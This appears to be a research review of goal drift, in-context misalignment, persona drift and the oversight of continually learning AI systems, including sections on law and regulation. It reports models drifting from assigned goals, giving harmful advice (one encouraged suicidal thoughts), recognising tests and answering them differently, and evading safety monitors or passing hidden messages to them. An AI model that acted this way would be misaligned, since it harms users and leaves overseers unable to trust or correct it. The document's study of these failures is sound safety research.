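Goal drift is easier to study when the experimenter sets the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each round represented one quarter, in which the agent could buy and sell shares. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch. If the agent shifted towards that goal, it received articles praising the new strategy.

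They measured drift by comparing the share of the budget that went into goal-aligned stocks in the pressured run, φ_e, with the share in a run without pressure, φ_b:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A higher score means more drift, and agents that do better under pressure score zero.

When the prompt stated the goal plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal, significantly reduced drift in every case. If the agents had adopted a new goal during the simulation, a few sentences at the start shouldn't have made so much difference. The agents given the plain prompt may instead have treated the emails as legitimate guidance about a loosely stated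 job.

Arike and colleagues also noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. An email explaining that higher profits would help pensioners influenced the agents more than a blunt demand did. Much as with the lender's assistant, the goal of helping came from training, and the email gave the agents a new belief about what would help.

In a harder version, the experimenters told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it was slow to sell a few it already held. When the experimenters asked the agents to state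 their goal at the end, GPT-4o mini usually named one that differed from its instructions.

This result looks the most like a means turning into an end, so Arike and colleagues tried to find out why it happens. If the agents drifted because they had lost track of a distant instruction, any equally long text should cause as much drift. The researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower for almost every model. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced all of its own replies with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. An agent that answers with gibberish because its earlier answers were gibberish is continuing a pattern and has not acquired a new goal, and the agents in the original experiment may have kept buying profitable stocks for the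 same reason. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the newer models kept to their goal for all 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. Each model then took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

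A company might well have a new model continue an old one's work, so drift after such a takeover is a realistic worry. The models that drifted had resisted the same emails when working from their own record, which supports imitation as the explanation.

Ambiguous instructions caused part of the remaining drift. GPT-5 mini struggled to follow its goal fully when the prompt didn't say whether the budget included shares the agent already owned, but succeeded consistently once the prompt said that it did. In other runs with explicit wording, most models put new money into the right stocks but still failed to sell the old ones. These models had identified the goal correctly but didn't fully act on it, which is a difficulty for Millidge and Pope, whose argument is strongest on how easily a model learns what people want. However, the failure looks more like poor execution than a competing goal.

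In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt, without announcing the change, to call for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that didn't switch overlooked the new prompt or decided to disregard it. A model could disregard an unexplained edit without being attached to profit, because 15 rounds of past conduct strongly hint at what its job is.

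The researchers also built a hospital simulation, in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Models recovered from inherited drift much better in this task, which was simpler and had fewer tools. Only Qwen3-235B was still noticeably departing from its assigned goal after the pressure test. How much drift an agent inherits therefore depends heavily on the task. Both experiments make the agent choose between two clearly opposed goals, a choice few real jobs would offer. The goals in both were written in a prompt, and Arike and colleagues say they did not study goals that come from training.

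### Bad examples in the context window

Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can produce broadly harmful behaviour, and Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the context window can do the same without changing the weights. If a few pages of bad advice can give a model bad aims, any agent that reads old transcripts is at risk. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect comes from reading harmful text or from being invited to continue it.

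The researchers took eight answers containing reckless advice about money or extreme sports. In one condition, the answers appeared as examples of an assistant replying to users, followed by a new question for the model to answer. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as extracts from documents. They then asked 64 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. They repeated this with ten sets of answers on each subject.

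Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with the documents, and about 30 percentage points more often with the examples. Some of the questions touched on money or physical risk. On 35 questions that didn't, the rate was still 28.6% with the financial examples, compared with 1.1% with the documents. In one case, the model told a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support and sink or swim.

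| What the model received | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Reckless financial advice as documents | 0% |
| The same documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |
| The same advice as a log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |

In a separate test, the same request to continue produced no misaligned answers when the advice was sensible. Misaligned answers required both the bad advice and a reason for the model to treat it as a pattern to follow.

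This carries over to unrelated tasks, so it passes one of the tests for a goal, but imitation explains it at least as well as a changed goal does. A model that has to write an assistant's ninth answer after seeing eight reckless ones can reasonably infer that the character is reckless. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following predicts the same results. When they added a system message that described the block as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to zero, from between 40% and 56%. Because that message was there from the beginning, the result shows how to prevent the behaviour, but not whether a later warning would stop it.

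Many models weren't affected. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents. Grok 4.1 followed bad financial advice in 35.2% of cases when the advice appeared as its own earlier replies, with a request to continue, but in less than 2% when a tool returned the same advice. For Gemini, the financial advice had the strongest effect with two to eight examples, and the effect weakened in longer contexts as the model refused more often.

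The distinction between evidence and examples also matters for memory. Liu and colleagues had Gemini retrieve documents from a collection in which half were harmful. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to questions on the same subject 1.0% of the time for finance and 2.6% for sports. When the prompt asked it to continue in the documents' manner, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. There was no significant effect on unrelated questions. A memory system that stores past work as a model for future work is closer to the second prompt.

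### Drift in long conversations

Users sometimes report that a chatbot has become a different character over a long conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this change inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a prophet, and averaged its internal activity in each. They then took the model's average activity when it was acting normally and subtracted the average over the roles. The difference, v, is a direction that points towards the assistant character. The dot product of v with the model's current activity, h, measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

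They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI and consciousness. In one case, Llama gradually left the assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide.

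A model that left the assistant character could give harmful answers, but did not always do so. Across the roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers. In Qwen, the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers to the questions that followed.

If a conversation had lastingly changed a model's goals, its next reply should depend on how far its character had already shifted. Lu and colleagues found little sign of this. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The model's character seems to adjust to fit each message. The earlier conversation still influences the reply indirectly by shaping what the user writes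 next.

Role-play is therefore the most natural explanation. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a related argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who describes the assistant as a fictional character that developers never fully specified. The model has to fill the gaps from its training text, and a long conversation about machine consciousness can lead it to fill them in strange ways.

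The main rival explanation is that the system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suspected that attention to the system prompt fades as other text accumulates. If a model attended equally to every token, a 200-token prompt would get 10% of its attention in a 2,000-token conversation and 1% in a 20,000-token one. Real attention is uneven, but the prompt still competes with more text as the conversation grows. This could well explain why a model abandons a role that a prompt assigned. It can't explain what Lu and colleagues saw, because their models had no system prompt.

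Real work can also change how a model talks. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with coding agents, most of them spent on software engineering. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy a personal question, such as its favourite programming language, and compared the answer with the one it gave after meaningless text of the same length. A model might explain in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after hours of coding. They tested 23 models on one representative session, and 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 3-point scale of how assistant-like their answers were.

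Ding and colleagues often found the drift at the earliest point they measured, and it did not build up steadily. Text from an unrelated session caused about as much drift. Compacting the conversation didn't reliably remove it. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity did reliably remove it on nearly all the models they tried, although control tests suggest that much of this effect came from the change of tone. A preference for Python is also very different from a goal. When the agents continued the same task, they made more accurate tool calls, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the useful context the agents still had.

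This need not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in character. They measured the model's activity while it discussed code, whereas Ding and colleagues used far longer sessions, set the code aside and asked about the model itself. A model can remain a competent coding assistant for hours and still answer a personal question more casually.

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in character by keeping their position along v above a minimum, τ:

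h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length one, τ is 5 and the current position is 2, the bracket gives −3 and the formula moves the position up to 5. It leaves a position of 7 unchanged. Applying the formula to several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. This is further evidence that the character a model is playing causes some of the harm.

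### What each kind of learning has changed

None of these experiments checked whether the changed behavior survived into a new session. It couldn't have in a model with fixed weights and no memory. The refund agent had a memory, but its aim of satisfying customers came from its prompt, and it learned only a way to satisfy them from its past successes.

Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning is the closest thing to a new lasting goal. It changes a model's answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning, and it survives a reset because it is in the weights. But most tests of it use single questions, and a model playing a villain will give villainous answers whether or not it is pursuing a goal. To show that the model has a goal, an experimenter would have to give it a long task, block its first route to a harmful outcome, and see whether it looks for another.

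In the table, "lasting goal" means one that survives a new session and that the system pursues by varied means.

| Kind of learning | Beliefs | Skills | Dispositions | Lasting goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the context window | Shown: false statements and long reading change answers | Shown: models infer new rules and use new vocabulary | Shown within a session, in some models | Not possible without memory or weight updates |
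| Memory and retrieval | Shown, including beliefs that the system's own summaries distorted | Mixed: rewritten notes made GPT-5.4 worse at puzzles | Shown: a coding agent refused far fewer malware requests | Not shown; reflection that the agent saves is the most plausible route |
| Changes to the weights | Shown: SEAL learned the content of short passages | Shown: SEAL on puzzles, Cursor's models on code | Shown: weaker refusals and emergent misalignment | Not shown; emergent misalignment comes closest |
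| Spread between copies | Shown: OpenAI's agents shared findings | Shown: the same agents shared tools and methods | Partly shown: users carried personas to new chats, and contact may have made agents more willing to attack | Not shown |

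## How developers, evaluators and regulators can oversee a system that keeps learning

A system that has started to refuse less often or break rules no longer behaves like the version its overseers tested, even if it has no new goal. Its overseers therefore need a way to keep checking it.

### What a pre-release test can no longer establish

A test before release measures one version of a system. Suppose a full round of tests takes five days and the system updates every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor reports for its coding agent. By the time the results arrive, the number of newer versions is

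(5 × 24) / 5 = 24

If the testers then move on to the newest version, they will cover one version in 24. Testing every version would take 24 teams in parallel, and each result would still come five days late. The developer can hold back each update until its tests finish, which gives up most of the speed, or use tests short enough to fit into the cycle, as Cursor does.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss a slow decline. Jackson and colleagues describe this kind of check for Cursor's agent. Suppose a model refuses 99% of malware requests at release, and testers dismiss a drop of up to 0.2 percentage points as noise. If each of 24 updates lowered the refusal rate by 0.2 points, all of them would pass, and the rate would fall to 94.2%. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends comparing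 each retrained model with a frozen baseline instead. If the developer allowed a total drop of one point from the released version, the sixth update would fail.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show other ways test results can go out of date when a system learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it learns to give in when anyone objects. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Its original test report would then be wrong about both its hacking skills and its refusals, and repeating the same tests might not reveal the change.

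The developer also loses some of the benefit of leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that the system can learn that material later. An attacker could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to spot than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

Continual learning could produce too many separate systems to test thoroughly. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk she updated in 2026, AI researcher Stephanie Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 500 × 60 × 24 = 720,000 versions a day. Chan argues that current evaluations and the reinforcement learning that first gives a model its safe habits both cost too much to run continually.

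### Testing where the learning leads

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that if a general-purpose system learns separately for each user, nobody can test it after every update. They propose studying how its behaviour changes from its profile at release as it gains experience. Evaluators would map the behaviours that ordinary use or a deliberate attack can produce, and forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

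To make the map, they would build a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of the system learn over many sessions. Some copies would get inputs written by the evaluators, including attacks. Others would talk to simulated users who react to their replies, or would act as agents and choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the sandbox would pause learning, test each copy and then resume learning.

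This would give a rough estimate of how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour. If none of 300 simulated copies behaves badly, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3/n for n clean trials). In a product with a million users, that would be 10,000 copies.

The sandbox records would also serve as training data for a monitor that forecasts whether a released copy is likely to become unsafe, ideally early enough for someone to intervene. Each record would combine a copy's state and its next interactions with the behaviour that the evaluators measured afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a working example, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues, but it covers only learning within a context window.

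Forecasts might fail if small differences between copies grow quickly, as they do in weather. If the difference between two copies doubled with every session, a difference of 0.001 would reach 0.1 after log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 3.3 sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues think AI systems could plausibly behave this way, but nobody has measured how far ahead such forecasts would work.

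A system might also settle into one of several patterns of behaviour and rarely leave it. For example, a memory system that keeps retrieving its own old notes may rely on them more and more. Testers can prove that a bad pattern exists from a single bad run in the sandbox, but they can't rule one out however many good runs they see.

Realistic test memories are also hard to make. Evaluators can generate a memory as large as one from months of real use, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* relays Alex Mallen's point that the chains of cause and effect in a real memory are much harder to fake. For example, a dispute in March might make an agent distrust a supplier and handle an order differently in May, which might lead a manager to change the agent's instructions. Invented notes are unlikely to contain many histories like that.

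Developers could make forecasting easier through the design of the system. One option is a contractive update rule, under which two copies with different states z and z′ move closer together when they receive the same input:

‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ ≤ c‖z − z′‖, with c < 1

Here F is the update. With c = 0.9, any initial difference shrinks to at most 35% of its original size after ten updates, so an error in measuring the starting state soon stops mattering. The effect of an old experience fades in the same way, which is a serious drawback in a system people want for its memory.

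The proposal is still a research agenda. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's memory systems, because only experiments can show how serious these obstacles are. The Oxford group's argument isn't independent support, because Fazl Barez, who wrote it, also co-wrote the proposal.

### What company risk reports cover

Developers publish their own risk assessments when they release major models. Mallen reviewed these for Redwood Research in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading between instances during a particular model's deployment. The documents for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model, though OpenAI's gave more relevant evidence than the other two. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed that risk overall but did not mention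 misalignment spreading between instances.

Anthropic addressed the subject before Mythos, in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. One part of that report has the same title as the section Mallen praises and covers constraints on the spread of complex plans and of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

In the Mythos report, Anthropic argues that an instance with a bad aim would have to pass it on through text, such as code, internal messages or posts that it asks users to publish. Automated monitors or employees look at most of these channels, so Anthropic considers the remaining risk low. Its tests only partly support this argument. The monitors caught 14 of 15 attacks that a model devised, but a METR staff member's best strategy got past them almost every time.

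Anthropic acknowledges that its defences depend significantly on attackers not knowing the weak points. This is a bigger problem for a system that keeps learning, because if one agent finds a weak point by accident and records it in shared notes, every agent that reads the notes then has that information.

Mallen thinks Anthropic's analysis is largely good but has too little influence on Anthropic's conclusions, because the later sections on overall risk never refer to it. He recommends adding the spread of misalignment as a separate risk pathway. He also wants the overall assessment to consider whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout deployment, instead of assuming that they do.

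Anthropic later published a 186-page risk report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents justify more caution, but they concern what models did during tests, whereas Mallen asks whether models' motivations change over months of use.

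In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expected to publish a new edition every three to six months. That schedule suits models released as numbered versions every two or three months. A model that changed every five hours would go through roughly 430 to 860 versions between reports.

### Limiting what a system can learn

Storing what a system learns as readable text is probably the easiest remedy, since current products already do this for much of what they learn. A filter can then check only what the system kept instead of everything it read, though it would probably have approved the bug-fixing notes that weakened the coding agent's refusals.

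The main drawback of relying on text may be lower ability. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that readable, bounded updates may be enough for most jobs, while the hardest research may need unbounded changes to the weights. According to the paper, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, though competition from openly available ones could push them to. They might instead keep such agents for internal use and sell tested snapshots. This would protect customers, but the hardest oversight problem would remain inside the companies, where outsiders can see the least.

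A limit on drift would let a system learn until it had moved too far from the tested version, then trigger new tests. Whether this works depends on how the developer measures distance. The coding agent's refusal rate for malware requests fell by 45 percentage points when it used its notes. If such requests made up 1% of the comparison questions and nothing else changed, the overall refusal rate would fall by 0.45 points, and a limit of one point would not trigger new tests. A developer therefore needs separate limits for the behaviour that matters most, and has to know in advance what that is.

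Developers can also reduce drift by choosing which examples a model learns from. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, moved models back towards their behaviour before safety training. Examples with moderate gradients taught the new task with little loss of alignment. Filtering out the large-gradient examples preserved alignment well in Qwen models but helped only modestly in Llama 3.1, and it required 51% more computation.

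A stricter approach is to require approval before an update takes effect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes one version, in which the system tries again whenever a monitor rejects its output and learns only from output the monitor accepts. The essay predicts little loss of ability from this but reports no experiment that tests it. The system may also gradually learn to produce bad outputs that the monitor misses, because each one wrongly accepted makes similar outputs more likely, and the system learns nothing from those the monitor catches.

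People can't approve every note that agents save to memory. If the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform each saved one note a day, reviewers would face 210,000 notes a week. By comparison, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos passed about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Human approval is more realistic for shared notes and new weights, because one decision covers many instances.

### Undoing, retesting and retraining

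A reset or rollback works even when nobody understands what went wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system well. They also suggest limiting a system's accumulated experience to what reliable forecasts can cover.

Rolling back to an earlier version worked for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o, and removing the memory worked for the refund agent. To roll back, the developer needs stored copies of earlier versions, and restoring the last one without the fault loses the least useful learning. If the fault stays once it appears, the developer can find that version by testing the middle one, ruling out half the range and repeating. With 24 versions this takes at most five tests, and each has to check only for the known fault.

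Repeated testing can make the tests less useful. Chan warns that a model may adapt to tests it meets repeatedly, particularly if the results become part of what it learns from. Developers can stop the live system from remembering the questions by testing a copy and then deleting it. But if they always release the version with the best score, they still select for good test results, which can have a similar effect more slowly.

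Chan suggests probes and metamorphic testing as checks that take fewer resources. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and they can perform about as well as monitors built on language models with a fraction of the computation. Metamorphic testing checks whether a system treats two cases alike when the difference between them shouldn't matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, which helps when the right answer keeps changing. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

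The Oxford group hopes to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each batch of updates. If researchers had identified 50 features that implement refusals, software could inspect them instead of trying thousands of prompts, and might find damage before it affected behaviour. But current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model, so a check built for the released version could give wrong results on a later one whose internal structure had changed.

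Continued character training tries to restore good conduct instead of only detecting its loss. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a general objective for this kind of repeated alignment:

L_align = L_pref + λR − γM

L_pref is the loss on what people currently want from the model. R is a penalty for moving away from earlier aligned versions, and M is an optional term for preserving a record of past preferences. The weights λ and γ set how much R and M count. A high λ protects old behaviour but makes old mistakes harder to correct. If the penalty uses only recent versions, it can drift along with the model.

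The aim of the training can also change when laws change or the developer discovers a new fault. Full post-training is too expensive to repeat daily, so each daily session would have to be small. Small amounts of post-training have repaired a model that was briefly mistrained, but did little for one that had trained itself.

### How later learning can help overseers

Learning after release can also make oversight easier. If an agent misbehaves in a situation nobody considered, the developer could quickly retrain it to handle that situation properly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that this could be more robust than the usual quick fix of adding an instruction to the system prompt. It warns that methods for teaching skills on the job may not work equally well for teaching good conduct.

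Memory lets monitors check what an agent has come to believe as well as what it is doing at the moment. A commenter on the essay adds that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because that choice is harder to fake. An honest agent with a good memory could also explain its past decisions better, since it would still have the context that current systems often discard.

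But more text doesn't always help a monitor. Anthropic tested its monitors on 20 difficult transcripts of misbehaviour, with and without harmless text around them. The table gives the results for the monitor that could also read the model's reasoning.

| What the monitor read | Transcripts flagged |
| --- | --- |
| The difficult transcripts alone | 87% |
| With 200,000 tokens of harmless text before them | 63% |
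| With another 200,000 tokens after them | 32% |

Anthropic considers the last condition less realistic because in practice the monitor runs many times during a session. On a set of Anthropic's own transcripts, detection stayed at 87% even when they were preceded by 400,000 harmless tokens. Extra text therefore weakens detection only in some cases, and a developer would have to test the monitor on memories as long as the real ones.

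The monitor also has to stay separate from the agent. If the agent can learn from how the monitor scores its work, it will learn how to avoid detection. Giving the monitor access to the agent's memories is risky when the monitor is a model that the developer doesn't fully trust, because the agent could use them to pass it hidden messages. Withholding the memories avoids this but leaves the monitor with less information than the agent has.

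### What the law says about systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in certain regulated products. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence what the system learns next. A lender, for example, finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people its system rejected would have repaid, so an unfair rule for rejecting people could persist however much new data the system receives.

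A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance, as part of the first assessment and its technical documentation. For example, a lender could plan for weekly retraining on repayment records, with fixed limits on error rates, but using the same system to screen job applicants would fall outside the plan. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* similarly requires a review of intended use when training gives a model a new task, but not when retraining keeps to the old one.

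The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported. A general-purpose assistant isn't automatically high-risk, so the two articles don't cover many systems with persistent memory. The Act also doesn't specify whether a system with fixed weights and a growing memory "continues to learn".

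For general-purpose models, the Act relies partly on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Learning from context adds nothing to this total, because reading isn't training. Even if it did count, the amount would be tiny. A model with 100 billion active weights needs about two operations per weight for each token, so reading a million tokens takes

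2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

or one fifty-millionth of the threshold. Yet that much text can teach the model a new vocabulary or change how it behaves.

A law can count later changes to the weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI includes subsequent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer in its compute total. Leaving out these changes matters less for the largest models, which exceed the thresholds before release, than for small models that become capable through use. A technology lawyer makes this argument in an opinion column in Mint, citing the small model that learned to solve visual puzzles by training itself.

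The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to approve changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority for predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled medical software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

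For example, the plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the updated version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a reserved set of scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The developer could not release an update under the plan if it failed either test or began diagnosing tumours.

The precedent works best for live training like Cursor's, which produces distinct versions that the developer can test before release. It is harder to apply to a personal assistant, which has many uses, often has no agreed right answer to be tested against, and holds a different memory for every user. A plan for such a product would probably have to limit what the system may store, require tests on copies with realistic memories, and specify when to reset it. The system would still need some monitoring after approval.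 Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Vokinger and colleagues, who argue for monitoring and standard tests while a medical device learns.

The Mint column also proposes a liability rule. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continued learning, but their responsibility would end there, as an electricity company's ends at the meter. Whoever deployed the system would be strictly liable for harm, regardless of the precautions they took. This would give a hospital or law firm a strong reason to choose a system whose learning it could inspect and undo.

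But the comparison with electricity understates the developer's role. The developer designs how a system learns. Narrow training on bad car advice has made a model recommend robbing a bank, which a customer who supplied the examples could hardly have predicted. The Oxford group adds that investigators may be unable to tell whether harm came from the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two. A log of what the system learned and when would help them find out, and it would be much easier to use if the system had stored its lessons as text.
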